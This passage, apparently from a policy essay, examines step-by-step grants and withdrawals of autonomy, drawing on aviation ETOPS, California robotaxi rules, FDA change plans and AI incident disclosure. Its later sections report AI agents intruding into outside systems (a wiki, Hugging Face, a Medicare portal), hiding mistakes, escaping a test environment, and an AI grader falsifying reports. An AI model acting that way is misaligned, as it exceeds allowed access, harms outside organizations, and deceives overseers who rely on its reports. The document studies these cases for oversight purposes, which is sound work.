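
For coding agents, the timing test and the new-failures test give different results. Anthropic published the comparison with the average user at the same time as the change it justified, which is a reason for suspicion. But auto mode beat the paid testers by far too much for favorable wording to explain, so the new-failures test deserves more weight here. It is still uncertain how auto mode compares with careful users, and Anthropic could find out by repeating the trial with them.

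The timing test gives different results for California's rule and the freeway ban that followed. The state published its new measures in April, but it based the November ban largely on how often Waymo's cars entered closed lanes, for which it had announced no limit. Waymo could reasonably complain that it didn't know how many entries were too many. But if the state had waited to publish a limit, road crews would have faced the hazard in the meantime. A regulator should have to announce its standard before widening a permission, but it needs more freedom to withdraw one in an emergency.

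We can't decide the moderation case with these tests. Outsiders can see both kinds of failure because Meta still reports them, but people who weigh wrongful removals and violent videos differently will disagree about whether Meta learned anything.

All four changes pass the direction test, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The test is more useful for a long series of small decisions inside one organization. NASA's decisions about burned O-rings would have failed it, because the agency waived its one formal launch constraint for every flight.

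The new-failures test works best in trading, where a bad rule can cause a thousand visible problems in a day. It is least useful for catastrophic risks, where the failures that matter most may not have happened yet. There, a company could do well on the other four tests by publishing early, keeping an archive, accepting some loss and tightening a few rules, and still have a threshold in the wrong place.

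None of the five tests detects a change that nobody wrote down, such as the shift from purple to blue in the dot experiment. An organization can look for such changes by keeping old cases and having its current reviewers grade them again, mixed in with new ones. Suppose the shoe shop saved 200 difficult refunds from its first year, of which the auditor had rejected 40. If the auditor now rejects only 25 of the same refunds under the same written rule, the shop is applying a looser standard than it thinks. The shop would then need to check whether paying the 15 refunds that the auditor no longer rejects would have been a mistake.

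## Rules for granting autonomy in steps

A standard can loosen unnoticed when nobody has to reconsider whether a system should keep its permission or get a wider one. Some regulators force that decision by expanding permissions in steps and asking for evidence at each one. One of the longest-running examples is the limit on how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport.

### Two engines over the ocean

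If one engine of a twin-engine plane fails, the other has to keep running until the plane reaches an airport. Since 1953, American airlines have had to keep these planes within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at one-engine speed, unless the regulator allows more time. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2008 guidance, *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)*, traces the rule to 1936, when airlines had to show that there was a landing field at least every 100 miles.

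By the 1980s jet engines had become much more reliable, and airlines wanted to fly twin-engine planes from the United States to Europe. The FAA allowed this through a program called ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes. The shutdown rates below come from the FAA's *Appendix K*, and the experience requirements come from its final rule, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007).

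| Farthest from an airport | Allowed since | Most engine shutdowns in flight per 1,000 engine-hours | What the airline needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1953 | No set rate | No special approval |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | A year of flying that airplane and engine |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | A year of 120-minute operations |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 2007, with a limited exception from 2000 | 0.01 | Approval that usually covers only a particular region |

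A rate of 0.02 means one shutdown per 50,000 engine-hours. The required rate falls faster than the distance grows because the main danger is losing both engines. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is proportional to the square of the shutdown rate multiplied by how long the plane has to fly on one engine. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) also squares the shutdown rate in its risk model. Going from 120 minutes to 180 makes the longest diversion 1.5 times as long, but cutting the rate from 0.05 to 0.02 multiplies its square by 0.16. For planes that just meet each limit, the risk of losing both engines on the longest diversion therefore falls by about three-quarters (1.5 × 0.16 = 0.24).

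### Why the number came first

A manufacturer seeking approval for 180 minutes knew the required rate before its new engine had a record. If the FAA had set the limit after seeing each engine's record, the manufacturer could have argued for whatever rate its engine had already reached.

The known target also gave companies a reason to find out why engines were stopping. A plane with a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 could begin 120-minute flights only if its manufacturer listed repairs and procedures that would bring the rate down to 0.02. When the program began, the FAA considered 0.02 the best rate the industry could achieve. By 2007 the rate was 0.01 or lower, and twins were making more than 1,000 ETOPS flights a day, compared with fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985. The FAA credits ETOPS with much of the improvement in engine reliability. That is plausible, but engines on larger planes improved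 too, so some of the progress might have happened anyway.

However, the FAA didn't plan all the steps in advance. It raised the ceiling to 180 minutes in 1988 after seeing the safety record of the earlier flights. It adopted the 0.01 rate after engines had reached it, on the advice of a working group of more than 50 people that included airlines and manufacturers. ETOPS does well at setting the criterion before the evidence comes in for each new airplane, but less well for the program as a whole.

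ETOPS also allows evidence to be collected where failures do little harm. An airplane and engine combination normally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours of service worldwide, on any route. A shutdown over Kansas, where airports are close by, counts as much as one over the Atlantic. At the 0.02 limit, 250,000 hours would bring only five shutdowns on average, so chance can still affect the result. An engine with a true rate of 0.03 would have five or fewer about 24% of the time.

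The FAA keeps monitoring after it grants approval. It uses the average rate over the past 12 months, updated monthly, so an excellent record from five years ago can't hide a recent decline.

The shutdown rate can't account for every way to lose both engines. In 1983 a twin-engine plane landed without power in North America because its crew had too little fuel on board, and in 2001 another landed without power on an Atlantic island after a fuel leak. In both cases a single cause stopped both engines, so multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent would have badly underestimated the danger. To address this, the 2007 rule required new designs to warn the crew while there is still enough fuel to divert.

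### What counts as a shutdown

When an airline's engine shutdown rate determines where it may fly, people argue about what counts as a shutdown. In many of the comments on the 2007 rule, people sought to count fewer events or to soften the consequences of a high rate. Some had argued that briefly switching an engine off and on wasn't a shutdown if the engine then ran normally, but the FAA decided that it was. The FAA doesn't count an engine that the crew leaves running, even if it gives no usable thrust for the rest of the flight. An airline could use that gap to lower its rate, although the FAA requires manufacturers relying on a service record to list such events separately when they apply.

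A strict limit can also be unfair to small airlines. An airline that flies ten twin-engine planes for 10 hours a day logs 73,000 engine-hours a year. One shutdown raises its rate to 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the 0.01 limit, for the next 12 months, while an airline with 100 such planes could have seven shutdowns and stay below the limit. The FAA promised not to withdraw an airline's approval just because its rate was high. It looks for a common cause first, which is fairer but leaves more to the agency's judgment.

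ETOPS largely settled whether twin-engine planes could cross oceans, but their success led to a dispute over planes with more engines. In 2007 the FAA extended parts of ETOPS to passenger planes with three or four engines, because a cargo fire or a loss of cabin pressure is dangerous far from land however many engines a plane has. Operators of these planes objected that 35 years of experience showed the rules to be unnecessary. The FAA kept the extension but dropped its maintenance requirements for these planes and exempted their all-cargo flights from most of the rule.

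Airlines and manufacturers pay for the extra maintenance, testing and reporting. Waiting also costs them money, because a plane held to 120 minutes may have to take a longer route and burn more fuel. For the Boeing 777, the FAA introduced the option of much heavier testing in place of a service record. Under the current version, the manufacturer has to show that it has fixed relevant faults from its earlier planes, fly maximum-length diversions on one engine, and take a test engine completely apart for inspection. This option is expensive, but it lets an airline use the plane on long routes from the start.

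### California's mileage and the safety case

California's April 2026 rules for driverless vehicles set a minimum distance for each testing phase, first with a safety driver and then without one. The California DMV requires 50,000 miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, such as large trucks. Covington, a law firm, adds that 200,000 of the million miles required for heavy vehicles across both phases must be driven in California.

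These distances are too short to show that a vehicle is safe. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one in 16,700 miles. Human drivers in the RAND calculation had a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles, so a car that crashed 30 times as often could still plausibly finish a phase without a crash. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would cover 50,000 miles in 20 hours. For heavy vehicles, 500,000 miles without a failure rule out only rates above about one in 167,000 miles, which is still about three times the human rate. The DMV also announced no maximum failure rate, so the mileage requirement guarantees only some driving experience.

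Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a company might claim that its cars won't endanger road crews on freeways. It would divide this into smaller claims: the cars recognize closed lanes, they slow down when unsure, and remote staff can stop a car that makes a mistake. Recorded drives and staged closures could support the first claim, and timed drills could support the third. A reviewer can then challenge the evidence for a particular claim, perhaps by asking whether the staged closures included cones that a truck had knocked over. This makes the safety case much more useful than a record of 50,000 miles that may not have included any closures.

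The company writes its own safety case, so it can present favorable tests and leave out unfavorable ones. It can also drive its test miles on easy roads. The DMV's main protection is that its staff must evaluate the safety case, which has to cover at least 14 areas, and they can bring in outside experts. This differs from the federal approach. For nearly a decade, NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, has encouraged companies to submit safety assessments voluntarily, and they have tended to send general descriptions of their products.

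But the DMV also decides what is sufficient. Before permitting a commercial service, it has to give public notice and find that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk," a term the rules don't define. A robotaxi company therefore learns how strong its case must be only by submitting it, whereas an airplane manufacturer can look up the shutdown rate it needs. The vagueness would also make it hard for critics to prove that the standard had fallen if the DMV accepted a weaker case next year.

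Companies pay for the testing and paperwork, and must show that they could pay damages after a crash. A company with five test cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would need 50 days for each phase, so the mileage requirement burdens newcomers much more than Waymo. Covington counts seven kinds of change, including a change in the days of operation, that require a modified permit with more miles and more documents, which can cause further delay. If a company has to repeat much of this work for a minor change, it may put off a useful one. The California Teamsters union also promised to challenge the rules in court.

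### Approving a change before it exists

Makers of medical software face the same difficulty with updates. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. A company that retrains its AI every few months could spend much of its time waiting for authorization. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve some future changes along with the original device, through a predetermined change control plan.

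The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, updated August 2025) describes a plan with three parts. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make. It explains how it will develop and test each one, including the results the new version must achieve. It then assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. Because the plan has to name specific changes, a manufacturer can't use it to get approval for changes it thinks of later.

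The makers of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, have used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated software had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The developers tested it on patients whose data had not been used for training. They also compared the two versions within subgroups of patients, which guards against an update that improves average results while making some patients' diagnoses worse.

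The FDA decides on the plan, but the manufacturer runs the tests and judges whether each update has passed. A manufacturer that departs from the plan will generally be selling an illegal device. The FDA can then seize the device or go to court, which is a strong deterrent but depends on the FDA finding out.

A manufacturer could game a plan more subtly by testing retrained versions until one passes. Suppose a retrained version that is too weak has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer tested 20 such versions and the results were independent, at least one would pass about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20). A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring manufacturers to record every attempt, including failures.

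Another part of the law makes gradual erosion harder. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, they must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan. A series of small, unreviewed changes therefore can't become the new baseline. NASA had no such protection when its engineers judged each burned O-ring against the last one they had accepted. The baseline can still move, but only after the FDA has examined and cleared a modified device.

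Manufacturers pay to prepare plans for future changes, and most haven't found it worthwhile or possible so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found such plans for only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024. A significant change to any of the others would normally require another review. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, these reviews could delay improvements for patients. If an update would catch cancers that the current version misses, much of the harm from a delay falls on the patients waiting for it.

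### Certificates for agents

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would apply a similar idea to AI agents. A certificate would set the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent may run, given its model, prompts, tools and setting. To get one, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case," evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The outside body would then run its own private tests. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

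Feng and colleagues suggest that government agencies, nonprofits or companies could issue certificates, but they don't settle who would pay. If developers could choose and pay their own certifier, some would look for a lenient one. Testing could also be expensive, because the test Feng and colleagues propose for how much help an agent needs may require running all the tasks five times. Starting from a good guess would reduce that number.

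A certificate could show that an agent asks for approval before it deletes a database, but not that anyone reads the request. Users of Claude Code approved more than 90% of its approval prompts, and many turned the prompts off. A certificate for such an agent would give little assurance unless it also limited which settings users could change. Feng and colleagues recognize that safety needs a separate argument, and suggest that an autonomy case could be part of a safety case.

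The certificate would lapse when the agent or its setting changed. A new tool that can alter a database, for instance, would create new situations in which the agent should ask first. The developer would then have to apply again, though minor updates would go through a faster procedure. That exception is reasonable but easy to abuse, because the developer has an incentive to call an update minor.

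### Agents that change every few weeks

A year at each step works for an airplane that will fly for decades, but an agent that gets a new model every three weeks would never finish the first step. However, the FAA approves the airline as well as the airplane, and that part of ETOPS transfers well to agents. An airline has to show that it can maintain its planes, train its staff and track faults. A company that uses agents could likewise show that it keeps complete logs, can undo a bad change and answers alarms promptly, and this evidence would keep some of its value when the model changes.

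Writing the criterion down beforehand also transfers easily and takes little effort. Collecting enough evidence before the next update is harder. Suppose a company lets its coding agent publish changes to a live website as long as engineers have to reverse fewer than 2% of them. By the rule of three, a new version would need about 150 changes without a reversal to show this with 95% confidence. If the agent makes 100 changes a week and is updated every three weeks, that takes a week and a half per version, so an engineer would be approving each change for half the year.

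A plan like the FDA's would shorten the wait. The company could agree in advance that a new version keeps the old version's permission if it does at least as well on a saved set of difficult past changes. Some of the test cases would be new each time so that developers can't tune the agent to the test. This works best for narrow, planned updates. A new general-purpose model may have abilities that nobody listed, so the plan should also name the changes that send the agent back to an earlier step, such as a new tool or access to customer data.

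Three weeks is too short to build a sufficient record on rare disasters, however well the company plans. Showing that fewer than one change in 100,000 destroys customer data would take 300,000 clean changes, or nearly 60 years at this pace. The company would have to limit the possible damage instead, for example by keeping backups that the agent can't reach.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes software that automatically adjusts an agent's permissions when the evidence behind them no longer applies. Suppose developers have tested a trading agent only in calm markets. If prices start to swing wildly, the software could lower the agent's limits or require human approval, even though the agent hasn't changed. It would also stop a queued order that it had approved before the limits fell. The author has tried this only with a simulated broker, which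 shows that such a system can be built but not that it would detect the right changes in practice.

Software like this can respond only to changes that it detects. The auditor may have lost practice, or thieves may have learned what the agent accepts, without the software detecting either. A fixed expiry date is therefore useful, because somebody has to produce evidence and sign for another term. Otherwise, the permission continues even if everyone is too busy to review it.

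Renewal can become a formality, as NASA's launch waivers did. That is less likely if the person signing must report the result against the original threshold and explain any change to that threshold separately. Renewal also takes time. If each renewal took two people two days, renewing every three weeks would take about 70 working days a year. That could be reasonable for an agent that publishes to a busy website, but not for one that pays $40 refunds. The shoe shop could renew its agent's permission once a year and whenever the software changes, and send refunds back to the clerks if nobody has signed by the deadline.

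## Reporting failures and taking autonomy back

An expiry date forces someone to review a permission, but that person still needs to know what has gone wrong. If nobody has noticed that the shoe shop's software has been paying thieves, the finance director will renew its permission for another year. A director who knows about the thieves may still renew it if the shop no longer has enough clerks to take over. Granting autonomy remains a deliberate decision only if people can see the system's failures and have a practical way to narrow what it is allowed to do. California has gone further than most governments in providing both for self-driving cars.

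### Notices, zones and limits

Since July 1, 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance. Covington notes that the company must respond within 72 hours. The DMV can also demand information about risky driving or trips outside a company's permit without waiting for a crash.

An officer has to be there to see the violation. The rules also require companies to report some violations themselves, but a car that fails to recognize a school bus may not record that it passed one illegally.

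Local officials can take autonomy back for a few blocks and a few hours by closing an emergency zone to driverless cars. The company must order its cars to leave within two minutes, though a car stuck behind a fire engine could still be inside after that. No other driverless cars may enter, and the California DMV warns that violations can lead to restrictions or a suspension. Officials don't have to show that the cars did anything wrong, and the cars can return when the emergency ends. This makes a zone much easier to impose than a suspension, which a company may see as an accusation.

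For longer-lasting problems, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, with each limit suited to a different kind of fault.

| Limit | A fault it might suit | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet size | Mistakes whose cause nobody has found | Each remaining car is as dangerous as before |
| Place | Mistakes that happen only on certain roads | Passengers lose those roads even when they are clear |
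| Speed | Braking too late | A slow car can obstruct faster traffic |
| Weather | Cameras that work poorly in fog | Fog can form halfway through a trip |

### Crash reports and investigators

Companies must report crashes involving automated driving systems to NHTSA under a standing order. That order is poorly suited to a fault like Waymo's in the autumn, when its cars entered closed lanes without hitting anything. Waymo described that fault to NHTSA in its recall filings, which fall under a separate duty to report safety defects. A company usually files a recall only after concluding that it has a defect.

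In both kinds of report, the regulator gets the company's own account of what happened. Britain plans to add an independent check on that account. The Department for Transport describes a scheme in which a regulator monitors safety data from cars in use and can impose sanctions, alongside an "independent investigation function." The draft safety principles could help the regulator decide which incidents to investigate.

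Investigators need independence from the government as well as from the company. If a car had a dangerous fault when the government authorized it, officials investigating the fault would have to admit their own mistake. Investigators who took no part in the authorization have less reason to avoid that conclusion. NASA's internal safety staff lacked this independence because they depended on NASA for their budget. Britain's scheme isn't in force yet, so nobody knows how well its investigators will work.

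### When the developer decides what to disclose

No outside authority is watching when an AI agent does something its developer didn't intend, so the developer is often the only one who could notice, and then largely decides whom to tell.

On September 4, 2026, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites, after finding about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI had not done so because it treated the episode as a research matter, whereas it treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it promptly.

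Eleven days later, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can now flag a suspected case of misalignment. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other organizations will generally take longer. Employees who think their reviewers have wrongly kept a case private can appeal to senior leadership.

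These deadlines are an improvement because outsiders can hold OpenAI to them. But OpenAI adopted them voluntarily, and it decides which deadline applies and hears the appeals.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16, including agents that hid mistakes and agents that used data or accounts without permission. Most happened in May or June. OpenAI added four that week, all from June, and hadn't known about three of them until August or September. In one case, an AI grader that scored an agent's work didn't consistently flag the misbehavior. In another, the grader tried to submit false reports about its findings. A developer that relies on AI to find failures may therefore miss some of them.

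The 19 cases don't give a failure rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many failures the company missed when it searched billions of runs. A rival that published no cases might have safer agents, or it might not have looked. If people treat the number of published cases as a safety score, the company that reports its failures most openly will look the worst.

### Three months in Australia

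An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent entered the portal and retrieved public and non-public data |
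| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident internally |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed a government inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| September 11 | The agency's staff found the email |
| September 15 | They confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learned of the breach |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody believed it had accessed personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). He still called the breach unacceptable and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

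OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would shorten only the 29 days. If OpenAI had followed its 12-day schedule from August 12, it would have published the case by August 28, nearly two weeks before it sent the email. But the new framework would probably have put this case on the slower track because another organization was involved. That is a sensible reason to delay publishing details, but not to delay telling the victim, who has to fix the vulnerability.

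Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, and a direct contact in the government could have shortened the last. The breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. The agent started a national dispute about oversight, even though no Australian had authorized it and it seems to have done little direct harm.

### Whether the law covers testing

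The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2. Its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies had already volunteered documents but that the office considered them insufficient.

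*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations that could begin in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think it doesn't cover them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which is where both companies' agents ended up, though neither company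 intended this.

Developers would learn more slowly if they needed a regulator's approval for every experiment, which is a good reason to exempt research. That reason is weaker when an experiment harms people who never agreed to take part. If the lawyers are right, the Act would cover a model when customers use it with safeguards, but not when its developer tests it without safeguards. Laws against computer intrusion might still apply, but they wouldn't require the developer to assess the risk beforehand.

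### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees partly determine whether a company learns of its failures and tells outsiders about them. On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the breach independently.

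OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

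The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and hadn't acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they said they feared the company might use the dismissals to justify restricting outside auditors.

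Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has to protect confidential information, and it could reasonably dismiss someone who mishandled it, even on the safety team. But the dismissals could discourage other employees even if they were justified. People who don't know what they may tell an auditor will probably say too little. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns, and the company could also help by publishing clear rules on what staff may share with auditors. The researchers feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR, but that has not happened so far. METR was one of the four outside organizations OpenAI admitted in November.

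### Whether mandatory reports would be less candid

A law requiring developers to report incidents could leave fewer of these decisions to them. Critics can object that compulsory reporting makes people less candid. If each report could lead to a fine, a company would have a reason to define incidents narrowly, let lawyers write the reports and stop searching old logs. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its past runs, and the prospect of a fine might have discouraged that search.

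Voluntary reporting can discourage candor too, because a company that discloses more than its rivals attracts more criticism. If all companies had to report the same kinds of incidents, candor would be less of a disadvantage.

Aviation deals with this partly by treating accidents differently from smaller mistakes. Airlines must report accidents, but American pilots can describe their own mistakes to a confidential program that NASA has run since 1976. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly.

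A law on AI agents could similarly require a developer to notify the victim and a regulator quickly whenever an agent breaks into someone else's system, while keeping reports of near misses confidential. It could also punish concealment much more heavily than the incident itself, and require regular searches of old logs so that companies don't benefit from not looking for incidents. The objection about candor is a good reason to protect people who report near misses, but a much weaker one for letting a company wait before telling a hospital or a government about a break-in.

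### Why taking permission back is harder

When the shoe shop first let its software pay refunds, the finance director could bring back clerk approval the same day. Suppose that two years later the software handles 300 refunds a day. A clerk can check 60 a day, and the shop has kept only two of its five clerks. If the director brings approval back, the clerks will fall 180 refunds behind each day, and after ten working days 1,800 customers will be waiting. The director still has the authority to withdraw the software's permission but may tolerate an error rate of 5% to avoid the backlog.

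Meta's smaller moderation teams could face the same difficulty. Hiring people back takes time, and the remaining staff may be out of practice. The shop could prepare by keeping a third clerk, planning to check only the larger refunds in an emergency, and turning the software off for one day every few months. A practice day would reveal a backlog while the shop could still turn the software back on. But spare staff cost money, and the shop may have started using the software to save money.

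Customers also come to depend on a service. Refusing to license a robotaxi company disappoints people who hope to use it, but shutting it down later can strand someone who has sold their car. That loss is a legitimate reason to be cautious about withdrawing autonomy. It also means that evidence strong enough to justify not granting autonomy may not be strong enough to justify withdrawing it, so it is best to set the threshold for withdrawal before anyone depends on the system.

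A company that restricts its own system may lose customers to rivals that don't. Anthropic cited competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. Companies sometimes slow down anyway, as OpenAI did when it paused some of Astra's training for two weeks. "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," Altman said in remarks quoted on the blog thezvi. After its agents misbehaved, OpenAI also blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. Both restrictions probably slowed its research, but they applied to unreleased models that no customer relied on. Removing internet access from a popular product would be harder.

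A regulator can reduce the pressure from rivals by applying a restriction to every company whose system has the same fault. Market-wide trading halts work partly because no firm can gain by continuing to trade on the exchange while others stop.

### Narrowing or stopping

A full suspension cuts off every customer, so a regulator may put it off until someone gets hurt. A partial restriction lets most customers keep the service, so the regulator can impose it earlier and on weaker evidence. The company also has less reason to fight it, and can keep collecting evidence where the system still works well.

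A partial restriction may not address the fault. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis makes ten dangerous mistakes a month, and nobody knows why. Cutting the fleet to 100 would reduce the expected number to one a month, which gives engineers time to find the cause. But each trip would still be as dangerous as before, and the engineers would see a tenth as many examples of the fault. Running the smaller fleet might be acceptable if the mistakes usually dent a bumper, but not if they usually kill someone.

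A full suspension makes more sense than a partial restriction when the possible harm is severe and nobody understands the cause. It also makes more sense when the regulator can't trust the company, because a partial restriction usually depends on the company to comply and report violations. That helps explain why California restricted Cruise, which it had accused of misrepresenting safety information, more severely than Waymo.

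If an agent has broken out of a test environment, making that environment slightly stricter may not be enough. Until the developer knows how the agent got out, cutting off its access to outside systems is safer than shortening the list of sites it may visit. The developer should then treat restoring that access as a new grant of autonomy and set the threshold for it before running the tests.
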